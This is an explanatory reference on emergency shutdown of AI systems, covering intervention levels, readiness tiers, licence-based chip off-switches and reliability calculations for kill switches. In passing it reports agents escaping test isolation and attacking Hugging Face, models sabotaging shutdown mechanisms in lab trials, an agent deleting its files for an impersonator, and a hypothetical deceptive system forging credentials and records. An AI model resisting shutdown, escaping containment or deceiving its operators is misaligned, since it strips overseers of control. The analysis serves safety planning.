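# Readiness levels for the emergency shutdown of AI systems

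## What it takes to shut down an AI system in an emergency

An emergency shutdown of an AI system is a rapid intervention to throttle, suspend or stop it because someone believes it is causing serious harm or is about to. Newspapers and politicians call the means of doing this a kill switch. The idea comes from industry, where refineries and chemical plants have safety systems that halt a process when conditions become hazardous. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), a guide from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), starts from those systems to explain what lawmakers now want from AI companies.

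In *The Law of Stop*, a legal study covering machines from escalators to AI agents, Perez (2026) argues that stopping a machine is an institutional practice and that the button is only one part of it. An emergency shutdown capacity requires someone to notice the danger, someone with the authority to act, a technical means that works, and a fallback for the people who relied on the system. The fallback may be an older model, another system or a manual procedure.

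### Where a frontier model runs

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. Nearly all such models run in data centers rather than on users' own devices, and the data centers usually belong to a third party, as Mondaq's *Kill Switches In Artificial Intelligence* notes. The infrastructure spans many sites around the world, each with thousands of machines and backup systems that preserve work during an outage. The Indian Express' *What is a kill switch, and why is it hard to build* (2026) therefore rejects the idea that there is a single plug to pull. Much of what protects the service from accidental interruptions also makes it harder to shut down on purpose.

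The model is also only part of what has to stop. A model only produces output. If it produces a request to send an email, a separate program with access to the email account, often called the harness, has to send it. The model and harness together make an agent, a system that can carry out tasks with little human involvement. In USA Today's *AI ‘kill switch’ could shut internet*, Thinh Nguyen, a law professor at the University of Florida, explained that a harness may be 20 to 30 lines of code, can run almost anywhere, and can switch to another company's model when one stops answering. Nguyen concluded that only shutting down the whole internet would guarantee a stop. That may be true for a harness that nobody can find, but most harnesses have an owner. Perez points out that harnesses are conventional software, which the owner can stop by revoking a credential or cutting a connection, whatever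 the model produces.

Copies outside the big data centers are harder to shut down. A developer can stop a model on a customer's own machine only if it has remote access to that machine and the customer has not disabled the shutdown mechanism. Even a large model takes far less computing power to run than to train. The places that could run a dangerous system are therefore smaller, more numerous and less visible than the places that could have produced it, according to Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a white paper from Brown University.

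### Loss of control, misuse and malfunction

Much of the discussion of AI shutdowns concerns loss of control. In a 2025 report for the research organization RAND, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues define this as a situation in which "human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI", with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. In misuse, by contrast, a person directs the system toward harm, and in an ordinary malfunction the system does its job badly or not at all. Colgan and colleagues argue that the distinction matters in practice because in both misuse and malfunction there is an owner whom the authorities can order to act.

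Two events in 2026 show the difference. On June 12, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from two models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, after someone demonstrated a way around their safeguards. This was a shutdown over misuse, because the worry was what people might do with the models. In July, during an internal test of their hacking abilities, about 1,200 OpenAI agents found a way to communicate, though OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. They broke out to the open internet, and about 700 of them compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without direction from anyone at OpenAI. This incident comes much closer to RAND's definition, though its consequences fell well short of catastrophe.

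The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* uses a stricter definition, under which loss of control covers only a state where the operator can no longer prevent, constrain or reverse the outcome. By the time an incident meets that definition, the operator's own shutdown has already failed. RAND's definition allows for a late shutdown that still works, which makes it more useful for shutdown planning. Gruetzemacher's *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) distinguishes between loss of control incidents where regaining control is extremely costly and those where it is impossible. Shutdown planning applies mostly to the first kind. For the second, Gruetzemacher recommends investing in resilience beforehand, to restrict what an AI system could attack.

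### The chain of an emergency stop

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) reduces an intervention to four steps: detect, understand, decide, intervene. In practice, an order must also reach whoever can carry it out, someone must check that the activity has ended, dependent services must keep running, and someone must eventually decide whether to switch the system back on. Activation time is the time from the first sign of an emergency to a confirmed stop, so a delay anywhere before that confirmation adds to it.

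Detection can take up most of that time. In the July incident, the victim, Hugging Face, detected and stopped the intrusion on its own systems without knowing where it came from. OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. Until then, nobody knew the source, so nobody could have ordered a stop there. Better monitoring can give earlier warning. Perez cites an experiment in which a simple monitor flagged most violations three to four steps before the agent committed them. A software agent can take several steps before a person has read the alert, so such a warning is most useful when it triggers an automatic limit. Sienicki and Sienicki would allow a precautionary stop before humans understand the problem.

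Someone then has to decide to shut the system down, and people may fail to act even when the hazard is visible and the button is marked. In February 2026 a man fell at the bottom of an escalator in a station near Boston, and his shirt tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes, and none of them pressed the stop button, though anyone could have used it. He died ten days later. With an AI system, the danger is harder to see and the right to act is less clear. Somani and colleagues found no clear thresholds for when a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response. When a company sells other companies software with AI built into it, it may also be unclear whether the vendor or the customer's chief information officer has the authority to shut the AI down, a question raised in IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*.

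Perez offers some evidence on how often shutdown fails for lack of authority rather than technology. He had two language models from rival laboratories independently code some 1,400 reported incidents of AI harm. In roughly 80 percent of the 1,213 he kept for analysis, nobody stopped the system. Where a stop had been possible, what was missing depended on the type of incident. For deepfakes, fraud and other informational, economic or social harms, some practical means of intervening usually existed, but no one had clear authority to use it. For physical harms and incidents involving agents, the technical means was mostly absent. The exact shares deserve some caution because they rest on language models' judgments about whether stops that never happened had been possible. But the pattern suggests that giving every developer a better off switch would leave much of the problem unsolved.

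The person who orders a shutdown also needs to know who controls the right mechanism and how to reach them, and the recipient needs to know that the order is genuine. In one case that Perez recounts, an agent shut itself down, deleted its files and transferred its administrative privileges at the request of a stranger who had merely changed his display name to match the owner's. This was a false activation, a shutdown without an emergency, and it happened because the agent obeyed too readily.

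The opposite failure has appeared in laboratory tests. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues ran over 100,000 trials on thirteen models and found that some sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a task, in up to 97 percent of runs for certain models, even under explicit instructions to allow the shutdown. Because the situations were artificial, they give little indication of how common the behavior is in ordinary use, but they show that it is possible, which is reason enough to design shutdowns to withstand it. Perez concludes that a shutdown has to rely on controls that the agent cannot alter, disable or get around. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre has given similar advice, according to Gulf News' *AI’s kill switch*. It says emergency controls may need to restrict network access and cut the links between agents and the machines that run their models, as well as stopping the agents' own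 processes.

Confirmation is easy to skip. Gulf News warns that a dashboard showing no activity can make a problem seem over while connected services are still processing earlier instructions. It gives the example of an owner who stops an agent after it has sent a payment instruction to a bank. The bank still has the instruction. Someone has to check which instructions are pending, which have gone through and which can still be called back.

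Stopping a system can also do damage. In a chemical plant, an abrupt halt can cause the release it was meant to prevent, so trained operators shut the process down in a set order. Companies that have built a model into their daily work face a milder version of this risk. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio warned in ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* that their workflows could break overnight if the model disappeared. A fallback limits the harm and makes the decision to shut down easier. An organization with no workable alternative may have the legal right and the physical means to switch a system off and still be unwilling to do it. Small fallbacks are already in daily use. Claude Fable 5, for example, passed requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model and handled other requests as usual.

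Anthropic took nineteen days to restore access. It trained a classifier, a filter that recognizes and blocks certain requests, to close the demonstrated gap. Access returned in stages, and Fable 5 was back worldwide on July 1. Perez observes that current legal provisions on stopping AI almost entirely neglect restarting. The conditions for a restart matter even before a shutdown, because anyone who orders one without knowing them cannot know how long the outage will last.

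### Who holds each switch

An AI system can be stopped at several places, which Feldgoise and colleagues call intervention levels. These range from the chips and buildings the system needs to the software and communications networks through which it acts. Each level has one or more intervention owners, the people with technical control over the mechanism there. An owner need not be the system's developer. A developer can restrict access to its own service, but a data center operator may control the machines it runs on, and separate companies carry the traffic in and out.

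Every level also offers narrow and broad actions. On the network, an owner can temporarily block one internet address or cut the connections between many. In a data center, an operator can disconnect a single chip or the whole facility. A hardware measure can therefore be less disruptive than a software measure. Disconnecting one chip, for example, causes far less disruption than withdrawing a popular model from all its users.

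The right action depends on the incident. If a criminal is using a commercial model through an ordinary account, the provider can block that account, or the address it connects from, without other users noticing. An agent that has left its test environment without the operator's knowledge may require several broader measures at once, and coordination among owners who have never worked together. Feldgoise and colleagues advise matching the response to the incident by asking where it originates, which measure would halt it with the least disruption, who owns that measure and how to contact them, and how anyone will verify the result. These questions are easy to answer given a week, but an emergency leaves less time, so the answers have to be ready beforehand.

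Colgan and colleagues arrange the options as a ladder for one particular kind of emergency, an AI system that has escaped its operator's control.

| Rung | Action | Who acts | Why it may fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Monitor the system and detect trouble | Developer or deployer | The system conceals its activity, or nobody is watching closely enough |
| 2 | Disconnect it from the network or revoke its credentials, voluntarily | Developer or cloud provider | It holds accounts or keys that no human knows about |
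| 3 | Shut down the model | Developer | Copies are running on machines outside the developer's control |
| 4 | Shut down the facility | Data center operator | The operator refuses, is out of reach or is compromised, and a court order takes time |
| 5 | Compel network companies to disconnect the facility | Internet carriers and exchanges, and firms that rent out data center space | Many private firms have to act, one missed path can undo the effort, and the legal powers are untested or a poor fit |
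| 6 | Cut power from the grid | Utility, grid operator or government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the system uses computers abroad |

Some of these failures can occur even if the AI system is not deceptive. In the white paper's worked scenario, a mid-sized firm licenses a frontier model, adapts it for commercial hacking work and runs it on rented machines. The licence gives the original developer no operational control over the adapted agent, so the developer cannot carry out a model-level shutdown when the agent begins breaking into hospitals and utilities. The rest of the scenario assumes a deceptive system that creates extra credentials for itself and feeds its owner false records.

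Colgan and colleagues name four reasons why responses short of a power cut might fail: the developer is unwilling to act, the developer is unable to act, the system has turned the developer's own tools against it, or people cannot agree in time that they have lost control. All four would rarely occur together by chance, but they argue that a capable adversary might cause them all, because deceiving the people in charge and falsifying what they see would help bring about each one. They acknowledge that the ladder assumes a system that cannot quickly set itself up again somewhere else. Cutting the power is unlikely to work against a system that moves faster than people can find it.

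### Severity and readiness

The ladder ranks responses by severity, meaning how much of the system they shut off, from one account to a whole data center. Cutting the power comes last because it is the least precise and most disruptive response. A response's readiness level is how quickly and reliably someone can carry it out, and what it costs to maintain that readiness. Severity and readiness are easy to confuse because milder responses sound easier to carry out.

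In June 2026, the government directed Anthropic to bar foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees, while continuing to serve everyone else. Anthropic had no way to sort its users by nationality, so it cut off everyone. Perez cites a news report that the company had 90 minutes to take Fable 5 down. Axios' *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario* (2026) later wrote that the Commerce Department had forced Anthropic to take both models offline. That is a fair description of the effect, though the directive had demanded less.

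Because there was no narrower option, the shutdown also affected people whom the order did not cover. American customers lost access to Fable 5. Organizations using Mythos 5 lost access regardless of nationality. Anthropic had reserved that model for a few organizations that defend networks or run infrastructure, under a program that the government helped run. A narrower shutdown would have required reliable records of who the users were, which Anthropic would have had to collect before June 12.

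However, drastic measures are not always ready to use, and how ready the same measure is depends on who has to act. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at RAND, told USA Today that stopping AI in a single building or data center "could be trivially easy", perhaps a matter of pulling a plug. Colgan and colleagues found that US officials could not lawfully cut the power as fast as an emergency would demand. Both can be right, because Vermeer is describing someone with access to the equipment, and the white paper is describing officials who must first find the building and then compel its owner to act.

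## Levels of readiness, from always active to dormant

Three quantities describe how ready a shutdown is: its activation time, its probability of failure on demand and its yearly standing cost. The probability of failure on demand is the chance that the shutdown does not work when someone calls for it. The yearly standing cost is what the owner pays to keep the shutdown at its level of readiness, even if nobody ever uses it. This includes expenses such as on-call staff, exercises and keeping a fallback up to date.

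Speed alone is a poor measure of readiness, as electricity grids illustrate. Grid operators hold generating capacity in reserve in case a power station fails. Spinning reserve comes from generators that are already running in step with the grid and can raise their output. Non-spinning reserve comes from idle generators that must start first. In several American markets, both are expected to deliver within ten minutes, so they rank equally on speed. But an idle generator may fail to start, while keeping one running on standby costs money.

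The words hot, warm and cold come from computing, where companies keep a second site in case they lose the first. A hot site has the machines, current data and staff to take over almost at once. A warm site has some of the equipment but needs work before it can run anything. A cold site is little more than a room with power, cooling and network lines. The US government similarly keeps some cargo ships in reduced operating status, with a small maintenance crew aboard and a few days' notice to sail, though some have failed to sail in time when tested.

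Because all of these reserves exist to start something, while a shutdown stops something, the comparison best fits the fallback and the people who carry out the shutdown, since both have to start.

| Level | Activation time | Probability of failure on demand | Yearly standing cost | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hot standby | Minutes | Lowest, if people use or test it often | Highest | An engineer on duty day and night can withdraw a model from all users with one command, and an older model takes over |
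| Warm standby | Hours to days | Low to moderate | Medium | A data center has a tested procedure for isolating one customer's machines, but the technicians who know it work office hours |
| Cold standby | Days to weeks | Higher, because skills and contact lists go out of date | Low | A government team once practiced disconnecting a data center with network companies, and its members have since moved to other jobs |
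| Latent capacity | Unknown, perhaps months | Close to certain in a fast emergency | Close to zero | A developer's emergency plan calls for people to approve every action an agent takes, but nobody has written the software or hired the reviewers |

*This reference's own illustration. The time bands follow no industry standard.*

The failure column gives the expected order, but rehearsal can reverse it. A hot switch that nobody has pressed may be more likely to fail than a warm procedure that staff rehearse every month.

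### The slowest link

The levels apply to the whole process from detecting a problem to confirming that the system has stopped, so an arrangement is often slower than its switch alone would suggest. If a developer needs 60 minutes to detect a problem, 240 to decide what to do and 10 to carry out the decision and confirm the stop, the total is 310 minutes. An instant switch would save 10 of those minutes. The other changes in the table below save far more time without altering the switch.

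| Arrangement | Detect | Decide | Execute | Total (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 60 | 240 | 10 | 310 |
| Instant switch | 60 | 240 | 0 | 300 |
| Monitor that raises the alarm in 5 minutes | 5 | 240 | 10 | 255 |
| Duty officer who can decide in 15 minutes | 60 | 15 | 10 | 85 |
| Both the monitor and the duty officer | 5 | 15 | 10 | 30 |

At the starting point, this developer has a hot switch and a warm shutdown capacity, and it may be paying for speed that it cannot use. Its technicians might work from home and need 200 minutes to come in and connect their equipment. If someone calls them as soon as the alarm sounds, they are ready 40 minutes before the decision arrives and the total is still 310 minutes, so keeping them on site all night would save no time. But once a duty officer can decide in 15 minutes, waiting for the technicians makes the total 270 minutes, when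 it could be 85 with them on site. It makes sense to speed up the decision before paying for a faster switch.

### Ready for when, for what, and of what

In *Military Readiness* (1995), the political scientist Richard Betts argued that to judge whether an armed force is ready, one must specify when it must be ready, for what, and what exactly must be ready. Money spent keeping current units ready to fight now can't also be spent building a larger force for a war in five years, so a country can be well prepared for one and badly prepared for the other.

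An AI company faces the same choice about when to be ready. It can staff a control room for the models it runs now, or pay to design controls that will reach data centers years later. The second question is what to be ready for, since a switch works in some emergencies and not others. A switch like the one Anthropic used to withdraw Fable 5 would not have affected the OpenAI agents in the July incident, because those agents were not any company's customers.

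Betts's last question is which parts have to be ready. A developer may truthfully report that its switch works while a hospital that depends on the model has no manual procedure to replace it. The developer's technical means are then hot, but the hospital's fallback is latent.

### Default-off arrangements

The four levels all describe systems that run until someone stops them. A default-off system instead stops unless someone regularly renews its permission to run, so it needs a category of its own.

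*Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, made an early proposal to put a security module on every high-performance data center AI chip. The module would block the chip unless it had current firmware and, where the rules required one, a current operating licence. The main purpose at the time was to enforce export controls, which AI chip smugglers were already evading. Knight (2024), in *Etching AI Controls Into Silicon Could Keep Doomsday at Bay*, described a wider use: a government or an international regulator could issue the licences and cut off access to AI training by refusing to renew them. Tim Fist, who co-wrote the CNAS report, told Knight that permission to deploy a model could depend on its score in a safety evaluation.

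Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, designed a circuit for this. Thousands of small security blocks sit among the chip's ordinary circuits, and each controls something simple that the chip cannot do without, such as addition or the routing of data. Renewal works as follows:

1. A block generates a random number and sends it to the authorizer, probably through the chip's owner.
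2. The authorizer signs a licence that is valid only for that number, so nobody can use an old licence twice.
3. The block checks the signature and adds a fixed amount to its usage allowance.
4. The allowance falls by one with every operation that the block permits. At zero, the block halts the logic it controls, and the chip's calculations become faulty.

To run the chip without permission, an attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them. Ten thousand blocks would take up about 0.5 percent of the area of an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. Petrie calls the arrangement a deadman's switch and justifies it on the grounds that no one can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip that is in an unknown place, shielded and disconnected from the internet. A licence needs no such signal, and according to *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), a chip can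 check its licence entirely offline and the owner can receive a new one by physical delivery.

In Petrie's design, the allowance starts at zero whenever the chip powers on, so after a power cut the chip stays unusable until someone authorizes it again. The allowance counts operations rather than hours, so an idle chip keeps its allowance. An authority that refuses a renewal in an emergency cannot tell exactly when the chip will stop unless it knows how heavily the chip is being used.

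Petrie suggests licences that last for days, to give operators time to restore a broken connection or bring in a licence by satellite link or on a storage device. However, longer licences also delay the shutdown. If a licence covers seven days of steady use and the emergency can begin at any point in the week, the chip runs for another three and a half days on average after the authority stops renewing, and for seven at worst. This is far too slow for a system that is attacking a hospital. The licence still limits how long the chip can keep running, even if its owner refuses to cooperate or nobody can find the chip. Shorter licences would shorten this limit, but more network faults would then cause false activations.

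The effect of a missed renewal depends on the design. Petrie's chip stops working. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a scheme from RAND in which a chip without a licence falls back to 1 percent of its normal performance. Ten thousand such chips would still have the raw computing power of a hundred unrestricted chips. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) estimates that a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. A cut to 1 percent would therefore effectively end a large training run but might leave enough computing power to run a finished model.

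The chip also reacts the same way whether the authority has refused a licence or merely lost its connection. If someone destroyed all the keys that sign the licences, every chip that depended on them would be permanently disabled. A thief with the keys could keep any chip running indefinitely. Petrie recommends backing up the keys in several locations and requiring several independent parties to sign each licence.

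Requiring licence renewal does not necessarily remove the slow human steps. If a server renews every licence automatically, someone still has to notice the emergency and decide to stop the server, which takes 300 minutes in the earlier example. For inaction to stop a dangerous system that nobody has identified, renewal must depend on a fresh check, such as Fist's evaluation score.

An online service can use the same principle without new chips. Many cloud services already issue credentials that expire after about an hour. If the service stops issuing them, an agent that needs one for each task loses its access within about an hour. This works only while the agent has no other way to do the task.

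### What the hardware can do now

No AI chip with a governance off-switch is in use, but cloud providers can already suspend a customer's account or refuse access to chips. Ansari sorts twenty mechanisms by how close they are to deployment, and places hardware off-switches and remote disablement in the category "requires R&D", which covers ideas that are technically plausible but have no working prototype.

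Many of the components exist. The H100 can verify its firmware when it starts and can prove to a remote party what software it is running. Intel has sold processors with features that a licence unlocks. But CNAS cautions that companies do not usually design such features to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access to the chip. In 2024 it estimated that leading firms would need between 18 months and four years to build adequate security. Ansari cites another four years before enough chips would have it. If both estimates still hold and the firms start in January 2027, the mechanism would be widespread between mid-2032 and the start of 2035, and chips without it would keep running in the meantime.

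Politicians have so far concentrated on finding chips. The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would require a way to verify where exported AI chips are. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that in December 2026 the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to attach the bill to the annual defense bill, though Congress still had to pass the package. The same week, Nvidia said it would require some overseas cloud providers to use Fleet Intelligence, a tool that verifies the identity and location of chips. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that the tool covers more than 100,000 data center chips.

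Even the bill's location requirements have been contentious. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called them untested and potentially unfeasible in March 2026. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet them, though they never put it in writing and Nvidia has not confirmed it. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026) points out that the bill would let authorities locate a diverted chip but not disable it. Knowing a chip's location helps with an emergency shutdown, but someone there would still have to switch it off. Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027 that would require every advanced chip to verify a licence before going online.

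### MIRI's Off Switch

CNAS noted that governments could have these mechanisms installed and leave them unused until needed. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, applies the same reasoning to the whole AI industry. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) use the term Off Switch for the technical, legal and institutional infrastructure needed to halt dangerous AI development and deployment worldwide on demand. If governments used it, the Halt would follow, a global moratorium possibly lasting decades, until researchers could justify confidence that it was safe to resume development.

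Barnett and Scher want a Halt eventually because they think the present course will probably lead to human extinction. They argue that people who disagree should still want the Off Switch, since building it commits nobody to using it and the same monitoring would help against terrorism and the spread of dangerous capabilities. They concede that a government could abuse it for authoritarian ends and propose shared international control to reduce that risk. Even before any Halt, chip owners would have to accept tracking and inspections, and some measures MIRI discusses would involve monitoring individual researchers.

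Emergency shutdown is only part of an Off Switch. Barnett and Scher call it acute risk mitigation and place it first in a sequence, followed by a pause of months to years and then the long moratorium. The world could also begin a Halt without an emergency. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) lists the tools for emergencies separately. In an emergency, someone has to find the machines a rogue system is running on, keep it from spreading, and protect power grids and stock markets from cascading failures. A Halt requires governments to count chips, inspect the factories that make them, and limit training in every major country. A company with an excellent hot standby has therefore done little toward an Off Switch, and a treaty with inspectors would not stop a rogue agent within hours.

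Barnett and colleagues also grade each measure by technological readiness. Restrictions at the level of the data center, such as switches that cut off chips, get a "high" because they face no technological hurdles. Mechanisms inside the chips get a "low" because no functional prototypes exist. These grades describe whether engineers could build a measure, so a data center without such a switch has at best a latent capacity, even if one would be easy to install.

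By that standard, the Off Switch as a whole is latent. Barnett and Scher expected it to take months or more to build after world leaders decided they wanted it. They left open whether a US president who wanted to halt AI development tomorrow could do so, which legal powers would apply, and who would pass the order down.

A latent capacity can also shrink if nobody maintains it. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of AI ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. Even at the lowest rate, a model that takes 10,000 chips to train today would take about 120 in four years, if the training lasted as long. Inspectors who watch only the largest data centers would miss it. Chips are also spreading to places where nobody tracks them. And once a dangerous model exists, its developer has no known way to prove to a rival country that it has deleted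 every copy. Barnett expects no clear warning before the option of a shutdown disappears and concludes that governments should act early. This is a good argument for cheap steps such as a register of chips, but a weaker one for expensive steps, because uncertainty about when the option will disappear does not establish how much a government should spend to keep it.

### Two hard cases

Suppose a data center has a tested switch that isolates a customer's machines in ten seconds, but nobody on the staff has the authority to press it. The equipment is as fast as any hot standby, but the shutdown has to wait for authorization. If the board can meet the same evening, the capacity is warm. If the company's lawyers first have to renegotiate the customer's contract over several weeks, it is cold. If no existing body can authorize the shutdown, the data center has no shutdown capacity, even though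 the switch works. An employee might press it anyway, but a plan that depends on someone breaking the rules is likely to fail when needed. In all these cases, the owner pays the standing cost of a hot switch. A written rule about who may press it would probably cost less than any improvement to the equipment.

In the reverse case, a government has the legal power to stop a system but no technical means of its own. That power is latent only if nobody the government can compel has the means either. In June 2026 the US government could not switch off Anthropic's models itself, but Anthropic could, so the government's power to have the models withdrawn completely was backed by a hot standby. The order demanded a narrower measure, barring only foreign nationals, and the government's power to impose that was latent because nobody it could compel had the means to do it.

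## Whether a shutdown works when it is called on

A chatbot's off switch can break without anyone noticing until they need it, whereas users complain within minutes if the chatbot itself breaks. Chemical plants and refineries have had this problem with their safety systems for decades, and their engineers have methods for estimating the probability of failure on demand, which is the chance that a system won't work when it is needed. The main standard is IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission.

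A typical safety system might have a sensor that measures the pressure in a tank, a controller that checks whether the pressure is too high, and a valve that closes if it is. Years may pass before a demand, which is an event that requires the system to act. Failures can stay hidden until a demand or a test exposes them, according to teaching notes from NTNU, the Norwegian University of Science and Technology. Operators therefore run proof tests, in which they trigger the system on purpose.

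If a cable breaks and a warning light comes on, the plant is unprotected only until someone repairs the cable. But if a valve rusts in the open position, nobody notices, and the plant is unprotected until the next proof test, or until an emergency if that comes sooner. Most of the risk therefore comes from hidden failures, and its size depends on how often the operator tests.

### How testing changes the odds

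Let λ be the rate of hidden failures per year and T the time between tests in years. Assume that each test finds every failure and that repair is immediate. At time t after a test, the probability that the switch has failed is 1 − e^(−λt), which is close to λt when λt is small. It rises almost linearly from zero just after a test to about λT just before the next one. An emergency can come at any time between tests, so the probability of failure on demand is the average over that interval, about λT/2. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Demand Modes and Performance Measures for Reliability*, also define the measure as an average over one test interval for systems that seldom face a demand.

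Suppose λ is 0.1, or one hidden failure every ten years on average. With yearly tests, the probability of failure on demand is 0.05, so the switch would fail in one emergency out of 20. With monthly tests, the probability for the same switch is about 0.004, or one in 240. IEC 61508 grades safety functions by this probability. The yearly figure is in the range for the lowest grade and the monthly figure is in the range for the next grade up, though each grade also has other requirements.

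The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508-6* (2024) gives fuller formulas that add the average repair time to half the test interval. An average repair time of two weeks adds almost 0.004 to the probability that the switch fails when called on. That hardly matters for a switch tested yearly, but it nearly doubles the probability for a switch tested monthly.

The calculation has to cover everything from the sensor to the valve, because a working valve is useless if the sensor is dead. An AI shutdown likewise needs detection, a decision and a switch. Suppose a developer's monitor misses one emergency in ten, its duty officer is unreachable one time in 20, and its switch fails one time in 20. If these failures are independent, the shutdown works 81 percent of the time. Monthly tests of the switch would raise that to 85 percent. Adding a deputy who can decide when the duty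 officer is unreachable would have the same effect, if the deputy is just as easy to reach and the two are seldom away together. Even with both improvements, the shutdown would fail in more than one emergency in ten, mostly because of emergencies the monitor misses.

### A second switch

A backup switch should reduce the risk further. If the two switches fail independently, the probability that both have failed at time t is (λt)², which averages (λT)²/3 over the test interval. With yearly tests, that average is about 0.003.

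Multiplying 0.05 by 0.05 would give 0.0025, which is slightly too low if the operator tests both switches on the same day, because both are then most likely to be broken just before the next test. Testing them six months apart would bring the figure down to about 0.002 without adding any tests. The divisor of three reflects how long the double failure lasts. Lundteigen and Rausand's *PFD formulas in IEC 61508* shows that a fault lasts on average half a test interval if it takes one failed unit to cause it, a third if it takes two, and a quarter if it takes three.

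However, two switches rarely fail independently. They may share a power supply, a software update or a technician who makes the same mistake on both. Engineers write β for the fraction of failures that hit both switches at once. The probability of failure on demand is then roughly ((1 − β)λT)²/3 + βλT/2. The first term covers separate failures that overlap, and the second treats the shared failures as if there were only one switch. With β at 10 percent, the result is about 0.008, and shared failures account for almost two thirds of it.

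| Arrangement (λ = 0.1 a year) | Tests | Shared failures | Probability of failure on demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| One switch | Yearly | – | 0.050 |
| One switch | Monthly | – | 0.004 |
| Two switches | Yearly | None | 0.003 |
| Two switches | Yearly | 10% | 0.008 |
| Three switches | Yearly | 10% | 0.005 |
| Two switches | Yearly | 50% | 0.026 |

Adding switches cannot bring the figure below the shared term, which is 0.005 here. Halving the share of common failures to 5 percent would help about as much as adding a third switch. One switch tested monthly also does better than two tested yearly with 10 percent of failures in common, and it is probably cheaper.

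A switch that runs on the infrastructure it is supposed to stop shares many failures with that infrastructure and with any backup that runs there too. An operator might have one command to withdraw a model and another to shut down its machines, but both might depend on the same network, login system and cloud provider. A fault in any of these would disable both commands, and the same fault may have caused the emergency. In October 2021, a faulty command disconnected Facebook's data centers from the internet, and the outage also disabled many of the internal tools that engineers would have used to fix it. If half of all failures are shared, adding a second switch reduces the risk of a failed shutdown only from 0.05 to 0.026.

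A better backup would have its own login, network connection and power supply, and preferably its own staff. For example, a technician at another company could open a circuit breaker by hand. This would be slower than a software command, but few faults would disable both.

### The price of a test

Testing more often reduces λT/2, but a test can itself take the switch out of service, for example while technicians connect it to a dummy system to avoid shutting down the real one. If each test takes a time d, the switch is out of service for a fraction d/T of the time, and its total unavailability is λT/2 + d/T. This sum is lowest when the two terms are equal, which happens when the interval between tests is T = √(2d/λ).

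If a test takes two hours, the best interval is about 25 days and the unavailability is about 0.007.

| Time between tests | Hidden failures | Out of service for tests | Total unavailability |
|---|---|---|---|
| One day | 0.0001 | 0.0833 | 0.083 |
| One week | 0.0010 | 0.0119 | 0.013 |
| 25 days | 0.0034 | 0.0033 | 0.007 |
| Three months | 0.0125 | 0.0009 | 0.013 |
| One year | 0.0500 | 0.0002 | 0.050 |

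Testing this switch daily would leave it less available than testing it yearly. Near the optimum, the exact interval matters little, so testing monthly gives practically the same result as testing every 25 days. Shortening the test matters more. If it took two minutes, the best interval would be about three days, and unavailability would fall below 0.001. An operator could also avoid the problem by having a second switch ready during the test, or by testing while the AI system is idle.

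Some failures go undetected in every test. A proof test might show that a valve closes, for example, but not that it closes against the pressure of a real accident. SINTEF's *PDS Method Handbook* (2010), which Norway's oil and gas industry uses, has separate entries for these failures and for time out of service, alongside the usual probability of failure on demand.

A full test of an AI shutdown is also unpopular because it interrupts the service. Closing a large valve in an industrial plant halts production, so operators often move it part of the way to check that it is not stuck. An AI developer could similarly test parts of a shutdown by stopping one machine out of thousands, checking every hour that the emergency credentials still work, or calling the duty officer at night to check that they answer.

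Partial tests help, but they cannot replace full ones. Suppose a monthly partial test finds 70 percent of possible failures and a yearly full test finds the rest. The probability of failure on demand is about 0.018, compared with 0.05 for yearly tests alone. But if the developer never runs the full test, the other 30 percent of failures go undetected. After five years, there is a 14 percent chance that one of them has disabled the switch, even if every monthly test has passed.

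### Voting among monitors

False activations become more likely when a monitor can trigger the shutdown without waiting for a person. Industrial engineers guard against them by combining the readings of several sensors. In the most common arrangement, called two-out-of-three voting, the plant shuts down if any two of three sensors detect a dangerous condition.

Suppose each monitor has a 1 percent chance of a false alarm on any given day and a 5 percent chance of missing a real emergency, and the monitors make mistakes independently.

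| Rule for shutting down | False activations | Chance of missing a real emergency |
|---|---|---|
| One monitor | About 4 a year | 5% |
| Any one of three | About 11 a year | 0.01% |
| Two of three | About one every 9 years | 0.7% |
| All three | About one every 2,700 years | 14% |

Two-out-of-three voting misses fewer emergencies and causes fewer false activations than a single monitor. It misses more emergencies than a rule that lets any one monitor shut the system down, but that rule would cause a false activation almost every month, and the staff might soon disable it. The better choice depends partly on the consequences of a false activation.

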